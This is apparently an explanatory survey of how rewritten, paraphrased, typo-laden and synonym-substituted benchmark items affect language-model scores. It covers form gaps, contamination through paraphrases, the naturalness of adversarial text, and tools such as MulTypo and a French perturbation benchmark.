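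The form gap can depend on how the evaluator reads the answer, even for the same model and questions. On the ARC control bank, SmolLM2-1.7B did 8.8 points worse on the first versions when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but 8.8 points better when the model wrote a letter. Only the second result is inconsistent with no gap.

Ignoring the form gap leads to false alarms. One of Opoku and Banahene's tests checks whether a public form and its rewrites are interchangeable. When they are, the test should wrongly reject interchangeability about 5% of the time. In simulated audits of 200 items with no exposure, a form gap of five points raised the rejection rate to 31.5%. A gap of 8.8 points, the largest on any control bank in the main audit, raised it to 68.9%.

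### Do the same rewrites defeat several models?

A faulty rewrite should make more than one model fail. Opoku and Banahene therefore counted the questions on which at least two of their five models solved the public form but failed both rewrites. To estimate how many such questions would occur by chance, they repeatedly shuffled each model's failures among the questions, keeping its number of failures fixed.

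| Benchmark | Questions with shared failures | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

Unlike the GSM8K failures, the ARC failures clustered. All three questions had short or uninformative wording, so a small change could alter which option looked likely. One began "The suspension system of a truck includes the", and a rewrite changed this to "Included in the suspension system of a truck is the". Every option was plural, so the rewrite was ungrammatical with any of them. The correct answer had stayed the same, and the item had passed the mechanical checks.

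Clustering is a reason to inspect a rewrite, but it doesn't prove that the rewrite is harder, because several models memorising the same public question could produce the same pattern. The test would also miss a slight increase in difficulty across all rewrites, because the extra failures would be spread across the benchmark and shuffling preserves the number of failures. The test is therefore good at finding a few bad items but poor at measuring the average form gap.

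### Leaks that carry over to paraphrases

Opoku and Banahene tested whether a small score gap between original questions and their paraphrases means that a model gained little from seeing the originals. They deliberately leaked 100 GSM8K questions by fine-tuning four models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the public wording. They left another 100 questions out of training and did four training runs per model. Because fine-tuning can change a model's general ability, they subtracted the change in score on the 100 unleaked questions from the change on the leaked ones.

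Accuracy rose by 25.2 points on the leaked wording and by 19.2 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen, so comparing originals with paraphrases would detect only the 6.0-point difference. About 76% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. A figure above 100% would mean that the models gained more on the paraphrases than on the wording they had trained on. StableLM-2-1.6B did, with average gains of 21.3 points on the paraphrases and 18.0 on the leaked wording.

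On ARC, a leak raised StableLM's accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites. The rewrites kept the answer options word for word, so a memorised answer worked equally well on both. When the researchers reworded the options too, a gain of about 20 points remained, averaged over four training runs.

The models were small and the leaks were concentrated, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary training. But they show that τ covers only the advantage tied to the published wording. A model that has learned a question will often do better on the paraphrase too, and even a perfect estimate of the form gap wouldn't include that part of the benefit.

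### Rewrites that make a problem easier

Rewriting can also help a model. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics, logic and programming problems in three ways. Decomposition lists the intermediate goals. Typed reformulation presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as checking a claim instead of calculating a result. Concept reduction removes the story and states the underlying relations. Each rewrite had to keep the problem's meaning, constraints, goal and answer format, and the model that wrote it did not see the answer.

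A program screened the rewrites for missing numbers, changed units and leaked answers. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with its original, and people checked a sample. In a separate check, two annotators judged 240 approved rewrites and agreed on 95.0% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. For concept reduction it was only 0.34, partly because they judged so few rewrites faulty. These figures measure how consistently the annotators applied the rules, not how many rewrites were valid.

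Eight models solved an average of 56.0% of 1,064 original problems. If a problem counted as solved when a model succeeded on either the original or any rewrite, the figure rose to 83.6%, a gain of 27.6 points. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts. Zhang and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o-mini, which solved 43.7% of the originals:

| What counted as success | Problems solved |
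|---|---|
| At least one of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or one of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original or one of the stored structured rewrites | 76.0% |

The structured rewrites therefore helped more than repeated attempts or ordinary paraphrases. The comparison is simpler for decomposition because each problem had only one decomposed version. Average accuracy on those versions was 60.5%, 4.5 points above the originals.

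On classification problems, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points, but typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6. Zhang and colleagues used patterns like this to guide the choice of rewrites for another 1,064 problems. The guided method rewrote 18.7% of them, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points. When GPT-4o chose without this guidance, it rewrote a similar share, and accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

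Some of these rewrites may have changed the task. In one programming problem, the task was to add a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, to a list. GPT-4o-mini altered the existing list and failed. The rewritten question was what the list should look like afterwards, and the model returned a new list and passed. The rewrite may have clarified a requirement that the original left vague. Decomposition may also change the task, because listing the intermediate goals does some of the planning. The final answer is the same, but a benchmark meant to test planning now tests less of it.

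### Hard for whom?

The same change to an item can affect its difficulty differently for different solvers, so a variant that is as hard as its original for one group may not be for another. Sonnleitner and colleagues found that the effect of context differed between pupils with and without a migration background in eight of 24 item models in each of two areas of mathematics. Decomposition raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 19.3 points but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 2.7.

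But most comparisons don't need equal difficulty for every possible solver. Model m's form gap is b + δ_m, where b is the average gap across the models being compared and δ_m is that model's departure from it. When all the models answer the same variants, b lowers every score equally, and only differences in δ_m can change the ranking. On HellaSwag, where paraphrasing made the items much harder, Xiao and Cheng found that the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between scores on the originals and scores on the paraphrases. A correlation this high is easier to get when models differ widely in ability, as these 47 did.

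A claim about a single model needs more evidence, because it depends on the model's whole form gap. Human scores can show whether the variants are harder for people, as Gardner and colleagues' own scores suggested they were for Quoref. They can't show whether the variants are harder for a model, since a rewording may make an item harder for people but not for the model, or the reverse.

Whether to subtract the form gap also depends on the purpose of the test. In a search for memorised questions, the gap obscures the effect of memorisation, but part of it may be what a robustness test is meant to measure. For example, a model that adds whenever it reads "more" has a real weakness, and will fail the new coin question even if it has never seen the original.

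An evaluator can therefore claim equal difficulty only for a named group of solvers and within a stated margin. Small margins require many items. Suppose a model's result changes on 20% of items, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The standard error of the average difference over n items is √(0.2/n). With the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 points either side of zero. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 7,700 questions.

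## When altered text no longer reads as something people write

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, asked a language model to rephrase entries from a dataset of medical and non-medical queries. One of its rewrites of "Hair loss!" was "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" Both are medical queries, so the label is the same, but few patients write like the second.

Naturalness is how closely a variant resembles what people actually write, say or photograph. In text, it is easy to confuse with three other properties. A grammatical text follows the rules of the language, a fluent text reads smoothly, and a plausible text describes something that could happen. Each invented text below has only one of these four properties.

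| Property | Text | Why it lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "Ben he, um, he got like minus 4 coins" | Someone might say this as a joke, but it breaks the rules of grammar, stumbles and describes something impossible |
| Grammatical | "Coins that coins that coins bought bought have melted." | The clauses nest correctly, but readers get lost, coins can't buy anything and nobody writes this |
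| Fluent | "Anna's twelve coins has eaten Ben's eight for lunch." | It reads smoothly, but the verb should be "have", coins don't eat and nobody writes this |
| Plausible | "Fewer Ben coins 4 than has Anna." | The situation is ordinary, but the words are in the wrong order |

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, define naturalness as the impression that a person produced the text. They asked readers separately about the label, the grammar and the clarity of the meaning. The readers identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered. Such suspicion is only a rough guide to what people write, since a reader might also suspect that a computer had altered the joke about minus 4 coins.

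### Why it matters when the label is intact

Suppose a model recognises "Hair loss!" as a medical query but misses the mock-Shakespearean version. The model may depend on particular words, in which case it will also miss ordinary rewordings such as "my hair is falling out", or it may have trouble only with archaic English. Both explanations fit the failure on the odd variant, so an evaluator who wants to claim that the model lacks an invariance should test ordinary rewordings too.

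The failure may also have little effect in practice. If a style of writing lowers accuracy by 40 points but appears in only one message in a thousand, it lowers overall accuracy by 0.04 points.

However, text can be natural even if it is unfamiliar to a model. Benchmark makers usually remove filler words from voice-assistant data, so a model trained on that data may never have seen a command that ends in "if you can". People often say such things, so failures on them will affect users.

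### What the usual measures miss

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words or word pieces it is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A text has a perplexity of 40 if a language model gives every word a probability of 1/40. Garbled text usually scores high, so evaluators often discard variants above some threshold. But a lower score doesn't mean a text is more human. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human texts averaged 40.0 under GPT-2, an early language model, and machine texts averaged 30.2. Evaluators who always keep the variant with the lowest perplexity will therefore tend to choose the most machine-like one. It would be better to check whether a variant's perplexity falls within the range of comparable human texts, although that range is wide (the standard deviation for the human texts was 19.3).

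Grammar checkers find many apparent errors in ordinary writing. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran one on lower-cased film reviews before any words had been altered. It flagged an average of 10.8 errors per review, not counting capitalisation. The useful figure is therefore the number of errors an edit adds, though this still misses text that is correct but odd, such as the rewrite about the scalp.

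A classifier trained to tell variants from originals can detect differences that the other two measures miss. If it does no better than guessing, that is some evidence that the variants resemble the originals, though a stronger classifier might still separate them. If it succeeds, the variants differ from the originals but may still be natural. For example, van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found dashes in 26% of people's original stories and 72% of language models' rewrites. Dashes are natural in writing, yet a classifier that checked only for a dash would sort an equal mix of the two correctly 73% of the time.

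Ready-made detectors of machine text can fail badly on new material. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested one that compares two perplexities, and it was right 50.3% of the time. Its scores also tended to run the wrong way, ranking a human text and a machine text in the right order only about 22% of the time.

### Collected and invented edits

One way to get natural edits is to collect altered spellings that people have already written. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) gathered more than 600,000 of them from about 18 million sentences, mostly online comments. Their program gives each word a code for its sound, treating look-alike characters such as "0" and "o" as the same, and groups words that share a code. To alter "republican", it searches that word's group for spellings only a few character changes away and finds "republikan".

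They then checked which altered spellings of offensive words people really use. On Reddit, a spelling counted if at least 50 commenters had used it. In a set of 34 million news comments, a spelling counted if it appeared at all.

| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from online writing | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger, rules that imitate typos | 51.6% | 7.1% |
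| VIPER, rules that add accents | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug, rules that change characters | 0% | 0.27% |

The comparison favours the collected spellings, because some of them came from Reddit and news sites. But when crowd workers and professional annotators were shown a collected and a TextBugger version of the same text, they also more often chose the collected one as closer in meaning and more likely to have been written by a human. TextBugger's edits included "sutpid" for "stupid" and "garage" for "garbage", while the collected ones included "stuupid" and "gaarbage".

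A misspelling taken from real writing can still look wrong in a new sentence. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, inserted such misspellings into other people's comments and asked crowd workers to judge the results. Workers accepted 1,339 of 1,707 sentences (78.4%), not counting those in which they couldn't find the altered word. They most often accepted spellings that hide a second word in capitals, such as "repubLIEcans" (88.8%), and rejected more than 30% of those that dropped letters or used special characters.

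Edits made by people can also read unnaturally. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to alter film reviews so that a sentiment classifier would misread them. The workers could only replace single words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Four programs also tried to fool the classifier by altering the same 170 reviews, and other people rated the results. The sentiment column covers only reviews that fooled the classifier, and the naturalness column covers only those that kept their sentiment.

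| Who or what replaced the words | Kept the sentiment | Loss of naturalness on a five-point scale | Reviews with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% |
| Crowd workers | 58% | 0.27 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 86% | 0.32 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 82% | 0.89 | 92.4% |

The crowd workers changed the sentiment more often than any program did, and most comparisons found no significant difference in naturalness between their text and the programs'. The constraints probably explain much of this, because people don't normally write by replacing words one at a time until a classifier fails. The five methods rank in the same order in the last two columns, so a grammar checker may work quite well for comparing methods even though it is unreliable on a single review.

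Rules can also imitate speech. *NATURE* (Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) altered commands to voice assistants by adding fillers ("okay so", "if you can"), replacing words with supposed synonyms, or swapping in words that sound similar. It is easy to imagine hearing some of the results, such as "okay so add tune to sxsw fresh playlist", but not others, such as "add prior to sxsw fresh playlist", in which a program replaced "tune" with "prior".

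Fourteen researchers checked 120 altered commands in two groups. They found the label for the user's intention reasonable in 89.0% and 85.9% of cases, compared with about 97.5% for hand-picked originals. On average over three benchmarks, the stronger of two models handled 80.6% of the original commands entirely correctly, but 40.3% when a filler was added at the end. That is a large drop for an edit that produces ordinary speech, though both models are now old.

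### Keeping the label or keeping the grammar

Casadio and colleagues worked with two classifiers, one that had to recognise medical queries and one that had to recognise when a user was asking whether the chatbot was human. They wanted to prove mathematically that each classifier gives the same answer to every sentence in a certain region. They built each region around a sentence and its variants, so an invalid variant could make the proof cover the wrong sentences.

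Two annotators compared 290 variants with their originals. Rules had produced 190 of them by changing characters or by deleting, repeating, reordering or otherwise altering words. Vicuna-13B, a language model from 2023, had written the other 100. Pooling the two tasks gives these results:

| Judgement | Rules, annotator 1 | Rules, annotator 2 | Vicuna, annotator 1 | Vicuna, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
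| Label still correct | 89% | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Label now incorrect | 0.5% | 3% | 12% | 12% |
| Perfectly grammatical | 58% | 9% | 98% | 96% |

The remaining label judgements were "unsure". The annotators disagreed about the grammar of the rule-based edits partly because only one of them counted spelling mistakes. They also often disagreed about which variants had kept their labels, with an agreement score of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but both annotators found more changed labels among Vicuna's rewrites and more grammatical faults among the rule-based edits.

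This trade-off arises because a rule that swaps two letters leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so it has few chances to change the label, but it often leaves a visible fault. A language model can repair the whole sentence around a change, but can alter the request while doing so. One question was whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would make "you", the chatbot, a computer or a human. Vicuna changed this to whether it would make the computer "a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meaning as similar but the label as wrong, because the rewrite was no longer about the chatbot. Errors like this are harder to catch than a misspelling because the text looks fine.

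### When a rewrite is too regular

Newer language models shift text towards a style of their own, though they rarely write mock Shakespeare unless asked. Van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and measured 13 features of style. When the models were asked to improve the stories, each feature changed in the same direction across all three. On average, contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67% and a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%. A plain request to "rewrite" had about the same effect, and asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the effect by only 32%.

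The stories also became more alike, with Claude's rewrites varying less than the originals on 45 of 58 features. This matters for a benchmark because questions written by many different people end up in nearly the same voice.

Rewrites can be more predictable even when their vocabulary is richer. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that rephrasings by LLaMA, an open language model, had much lower perplexity than the originals and more even sentence lengths. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found that machine text had lower perplexity than human text but was harder to compress, and suggests that models use a wider vocabulary but continue text in predictable ways.

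If a model finds such text easier to process, rewriting could raise its score. *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, saw this happen:

| Model answering | Original questions | Rewritten by Qwen3 | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-MM-Instruct | 37.5% | 40.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.4% | 48.2% | 48.6% |

The study's explanation is that the rewrites contained stronger verbal hints, so the models could answer more questions without really listening.

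Other measurements don't show a general benefit. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered two small models' accuracy by 6 to 10 points. *Say It Another Way* (2025) used paraphrases modelled on how users write, and accuracy on two benchmarks changed by −2.3 to +0.7 points.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested eight models on three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. In every model-benchmark pair with a score above 60% on the original problems, the model more often failed at least one rewording of a problem it had solved than solved a rewording of a problem it had failed. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

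Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4. Invalid rewordings also lower the worst-case figure. If 2% of rewordings were invalid, spread at random, only about 67% of problems would have all 20 valid. A language model checked the rewordings, but the researchers didn't measure how well it agreed with people. Some rewordings added a persona, such as an artist arranging books in a studio, so they test more than the effect of smoother prose. Because the study counts the best and worst wordings, it doesn't show whether an average paraphrase is easier.

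### When unnatural text is a fair test

Unnatural variants are still legitimate when the claim is about the worst case, since an attacker can send any text that works. Dyrmishi and colleagues object that fake news and phishing must also convince human readers, so clumsy text is no real threat. Their objection is strong for messages aimed at people, but it doesn't apply when only a machine reads the input.

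Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues built a worst-case test by choosing, for each command, whichever of ten edits made a separate model least confident in the correct label. The stronger model's score fell to 28.9%, compared with 59.0% for edits chosen at random. A search over ten edits can't establish the lower bound on performance that they claim, because an eleventh might reduce the score further. The selection also favours edits that have changed the correct label, since a good model's confidence in the old label should then fall. The fourteen researchers had checked a sample spread evenly over the edits, not the hardest cases.

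Unnatural text can also show what a model relies on. Adding or removing a final punctuation mark cut the stronger model's score from 80.6% to 26.6%. People don't speak punctuation marks to a voice assistant, so we can learn little from this about everyday use. But together with the drop when fillers were added at the end, it is good evidence that the model depended on how commands end.

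## Typos, misspellings and other character noise

Typos seem to be the safest edits to automate. A program can turn "coins" into "conis" without analyzing the question, and most readers will see which word the writer meant. The label stays correct as long as readers can undo the typo and all arrive at the same word.

### Operations and doses

Programs that add character noise draw on a small set of operations:

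| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring letters | coins → conis |
| Insert a letter | coins → coinds |
| Delete a letter | coins → cons |
| Hit a neighbouring key | coins → coims |
| Drop a space | 12 coins → 12coins |
| Imitate a scanning error | modern → modem |
| Use look-alike characters | coins → соins, with a Cyrillic "с" and "о" |
| Drop an accent | école → ecole |
| Drop an apostrophe | j'ai → jai |

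Studies also count errors differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) sets a maximum of one to four edits per text. One typo affects 14% of the words in "How many hearts does an octopus have?" but only 1% of a hundred-word passage. Other studies set the share of words to alter. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) changes one character in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) puts a typo in every fourth, third or second word.

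The position of a typo also matters, and some programs never change a word's first or last letter. A random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, lets other people reproduce the same typos. The IBM software library *perturber* (Tran, 2026) gives every edit a name, explicit parameters and a seed, because small differences between programs make results hard to compare across studies.

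The coin question has 17 words, so a rate of 10% means two typos and a rate of 40% means seven:

> 10%: Anna has 12 coisn. Ben has 4 fewer coins than Anna. How mnay coins does Ben have?
>
> 40%: Anna has 12 coisn. Ben hax 4 fewwr coins thn Anna. How mnay coinds doed Ben have?

The answer to both is still 8, though the second takes longer to read.

### Can readers repair the damage?

In 2003 a text written in jumbled words spread on the internet, saying that the order of the letters inside a word doesn't matter. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tested this on 30 students, who read 80 sentences with swapped letters in about 40% of the words. They read normal text at 255 words per minute. Swaps inside words slowed them to 227, swaps at the ends to 189 and at the beginnings to 163. They answered comprehension questions accurately, but half of them reported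 not understanding a few words.

Wrong letters slow readers more than misplaced ones. Rayner and colleagues cite an older experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced letters inside words, and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the first letters of words. A neighbouring-key typo introduces a wrong letter, so it may be harder to read than the results for swaps suggest.

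The famous text was also unusually easy. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge points out that many of its words are too short to jumble, that most of the swaps are between adjacent letters, and that no jumbled word forms a different real word. The same rule can turn "the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient" into "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet".

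Early work on machine translation mostly assumed that people could read text with character noise. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) wrote in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* that people have no trouble with such text, but they checked this with one German speaker, who translated one scrambled sentence correctly. On German text, their own system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 34.8 on clean input, 9.3 when every word of four or more letters had two letters swapped, and 6.4 when every word had a keyboard typo.

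The score was 14.0 with natural errors, which were taken from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing. Belinkov and Bisk had such errors for only about 40% of the German words, so this score doesn't show that natural errors are milder.

Training translation systems on invented typos prepared them poorly for real ones. A French system trained on keyboard typos scored 29.8 on keyboard typos but only 13.2 on natural errors, barely above the 12.6 of a system trained on clean text. Training on a mixture of invented errors worked better, recovering between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to natural errors in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). These systems are long out of date, but the results still suggest that robustness to one kind of typo is weak evidence of robustness to another.

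### When the repair fails

Readers can't repair an error they don't notice. One extra space turns "The keys are nowhere" into "The keys are now here", which removes the negation and leaves a grammatical sentence. Swapping two adjacent letters turns "salt" into "slat". Readers may also notice an error but have several ways to repair it. Davis quotes the jumbled sentence "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or seraphs with pintos and petals.

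Typos in numbers are especially risky because the result is nearly always another number. If 4 is mistyped as 5 in the coin question, the answer changes from 8 to 7 and nothing looks wrong. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) advises correcting a misspelt word but leaving a changed number alone, since the change may create a different question that still makes sense.

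A typo can also garble the only word that identifies the answer. After Cho and colleagues' program changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about Chile, the question could have been about the country's capital, currency or president.

A typo can make a model fail without changing the correct answer. *Textraction* (2026) describes a system that keeps or removes sounds in a recording according to a written prompt. When every instruction word had one typo, 12.9% of the system's extractions switched to the opposite sound, because words like "keep" and "remove" determine which sound the user wants. A person would usually read "kepe" as "keep", so the correct output hasn't changed. The useful check is whether a reader who sees only the variant can recover the word.

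As with judgements of grammar, a typo that everyone can correct may still change the label when the task depends on spelling, such as correcting a text, counting the letters in a word or finding the bug in a program.

The same problem can arise in part of a benchmark. IFEval tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and a program checks the responses. If a prompt asks for the word "ocean" and a typo turns it into "ocaen", a model that copies the requested word exactly will fail the check. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* that damaged keywords may have contributed to the large losses they saw on IFEval, where GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 52.9% at a typo rate of 70%.

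### Protected spans and MulTypo

The usual defence is a protected span, a part of the item that the perturbation may not touch. Suppose the answer depends on three unprotected words and each word independently has a chance r of getting a typo. The chance that at least one of the three gets a typo is

1 − (1 − r)³,

which is 14% at a rate of 5%, 27% at 10% and 78% at 40%. Most of these typos are harmless, but a benchmark with thousands of items gives a program many chances to make a harmful one.

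*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MulTypo, a typo generator for twelve languages. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or as words such as "three" and "hundred". Zhao and colleagues also kept typos out of the task instructions. They concede that protecting numbers makes the typos slightly less realistic, since people do mistype numbers.

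MulTypo is designed to imitate human typing. It chooses words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. Within a word, it is more likely to alter later letters. It uses the keyboard layout of each language, and it swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands.

To test whether the results look natural, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where it averaged 6.0 and the simpler program averaged 6.6.

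The choice of program that adds the typos can affect scores more than the typo rate, so the rate alone doesn't fully describe a test. On mathematics problems in four languages, a small Gemma 3 model scored 38.8% with MulTypo's typos at a rate of 70%. With the simpler program, it scored 12.0% at the same rate and 26.0% even at 40%.

MulTypo also imitates only typos made on physical keyboards. It doesn't cover touchscreens, autocorrection, or Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out sounds and then choosing characters.

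### What people could still understand

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare altered texts with their originals. Each person judged 30 texts with edits that the researchers expected to be safe and 20 with riskier edits. The first group consisted of all the character edits, along with repeated words, wrong verb agreement and changed tenses. The riskier edits were deleting words, reordering them, replacing them with synonyms, and adding or removing negations.

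Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, repeated the exercise with ten medically trained people and added abbreviations to the safe group. They decided each case by majority vote, while the general study averaged the individual judgements.

| Study and edits | Kept the meaning or label | Changed it | No longer made sense | Tied vote |
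|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, safe | 94% | not given | not given | – |
| General, riskier | 39% | 12% | 49% | – |
| Clinical, safe | 87% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Clinical, riskier | 30% | 25% | 40% | 5% |

The figures for safe edits don't isolate typos, because both groups included changes to whole words. They may also be too favourable, because participants saw the original alongside the variant, which makes typos easier to decode.

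Even so, 94% was high enough for testing the models of the time. If none of the other 6% of texts had still matched their labels, a robust model with 90% accuracy would have appeared to lose at most 5.4 points. BERT's accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 90.4% to 76.2% when one letter was deleted from each question, so most of that drop must have been real fragility. Recent models often lose only a point or two, and the same rate of faulty variants could explain the whole loss.

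More typos also make a prompt more likely to lose its meaning or information needed for the task. Liu and colleagues applied MulTypo to 45 prompts from six benchmarks. Two team members checked whether each variant had kept both its meaning and the necessary information, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares the results with accuracy on GSM8K, one of the six benchmarks.

| Typo rate | Content preserved, six benchmarks | GPT-5.2 on GSM8K | LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K |
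|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% | 76.9% |
| 10% | 88.3% | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 63.3% | 91.0% | 58.1% |

GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the GSM8K problems at the highest typo rate, so it is unlikely that more than a third of them had become unanswerable. The raters may have been strict, or the GSM8K problems may have lost less content than the average prompt because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. The model may also have recognised some of the problems, which have been public since 2021. A rater's judgement that a text has lost content is therefore weaker evidence that it is unanswerable than a failed attempt to answer it.

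Liu and colleagues also rewrote prompts in the style of people writing English as a second language, using rules that drop articles, change word order or simplify sentences. Only 60.0% to 73.3% of these rewrites kept their content, depending on which first language the rules imitated. This was a smaller share than with typos at a rate of 10%. Another test combined the rewrites with typos, and 91.7%, 79.2% and 70.8% kept their content at the three typo rates. These figures aren't comparable with the others because the combined test used a different and smaller set of original prompts.

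### A careful construction in French

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, designed a French benchmark to avoid most of these faults. It has 4,200 triplets, each made up of an original item, a lightly altered version and a more heavily altered one. The items come from seven kinds of task, including product reviews, reading comprehension and mathematics. They built it as follows:

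1. Each triplet gets only one kind of edit: missing apostrophes, missing accents or typos on neighbouring keys of the French keyboard.
2. The light version alters about 5% of the words and the heavy version about 10%, or 2.5% and 5% for apostrophes. The heavy version keeps every edit in the light one and adds more, so the two differ only in the extra edits.
3. The program may not touch numbers, mathematical commands, task markers or the target words in questions about word meaning.
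4. It skips known collisions. Without its apostrophe, "d'eux" ("of them") becomes "deux" ("two"), and without its accent, "sûr" ("sure") becomes "sur" ("on").
5. Keyboard typos affect only words of at least four letters and never the first letter. The program rejects a typo that produces another French word, unless that word is rarer than about one in three million.
6. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, check every triplet for changes that matter to the task.
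7. Three reviewers with at least upper-intermediate French check the 26 triplets that Gemini rejected or failed to assess properly, and a random 210 of the rest.

The rules still allow some collisions with other words, such as "divisé" ("divided") becoming "divise" ("divides"), which are judged in context during the checks. Yu and colleagues replaced four triplets, three after majority votes by the reviewers and one because of a problem with the source question.

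The evaluation covered six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. At high intensity, accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 points, and only the drops for the two smaller Qwen3 models were statistically significant. Keyboard typos reduced accuracy the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points on the items they were applied to.

Even a thorough check leaves some doubt about losses this small. If the reviewers had found no faults in the 210 randomly chosen triplets, the true fault rate among triplets like these could still be as high as 1.4%. For a model with 80% accuracy, that would produce a false drop of up to 1.1 points, which is more than either of the two largest models lost.

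Yu and colleagues ran the altered texts through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted only corrections of the three kinds of error they had introduced. This recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points at high intensity. That part of the loss probably came from the misspellings rather than from lost information, because the checker had only the altered text to work with.

A small average loss in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. Tran reports that replacing words with others that people often confuse with them changed about fifty answers per model on ARC-Challenge but barely changed any model's accuracy, because newly wrong and newly right answers cancelled out. Yu and colleagues found that correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the model had given its top two options similar probabilities on the original item.

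## Synonym substitution

Readers may not notice a badly chosen synonym because, unlike a typo, it is spelled correctly. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested a language model that marks students' science answers. The model marked one student's answer, "The motor will go on", correct. A synonym-substitution program changed it to "The alarm will go off", which the model marked wrong. Deng and colleagues agree that the altered answer is wrong, but they still list the case as a false negative, meaning a correct answer that the grader rejected. Of the seven kinds of edit they tried, synonym substitution made the grader least reliable.

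### Where the substitutes come from

Edmonds and Hirst write in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* that perfect synonyms are rare, if they exist at all. Most so-called synonyms differ in what they refer to, the attitude they express, their style or their usage. A program therefore has to choose among words that are merely related, and its mistakes depend partly on the source of those words.

WordNet, a database of English, groups synonyms into sets, one for each sense. "Recommend" is in one set with "commend" (to express a good opinion) and in another with "urge" and "advocate" (to push for something). A program that pools the sets can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, which pools sets this way. Only 20.2% matched the original word's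 sense, while 75.4% matched one of its other senses. These figures are approximate because software identified the senses and a word from the wrong set can sometimes still fit.

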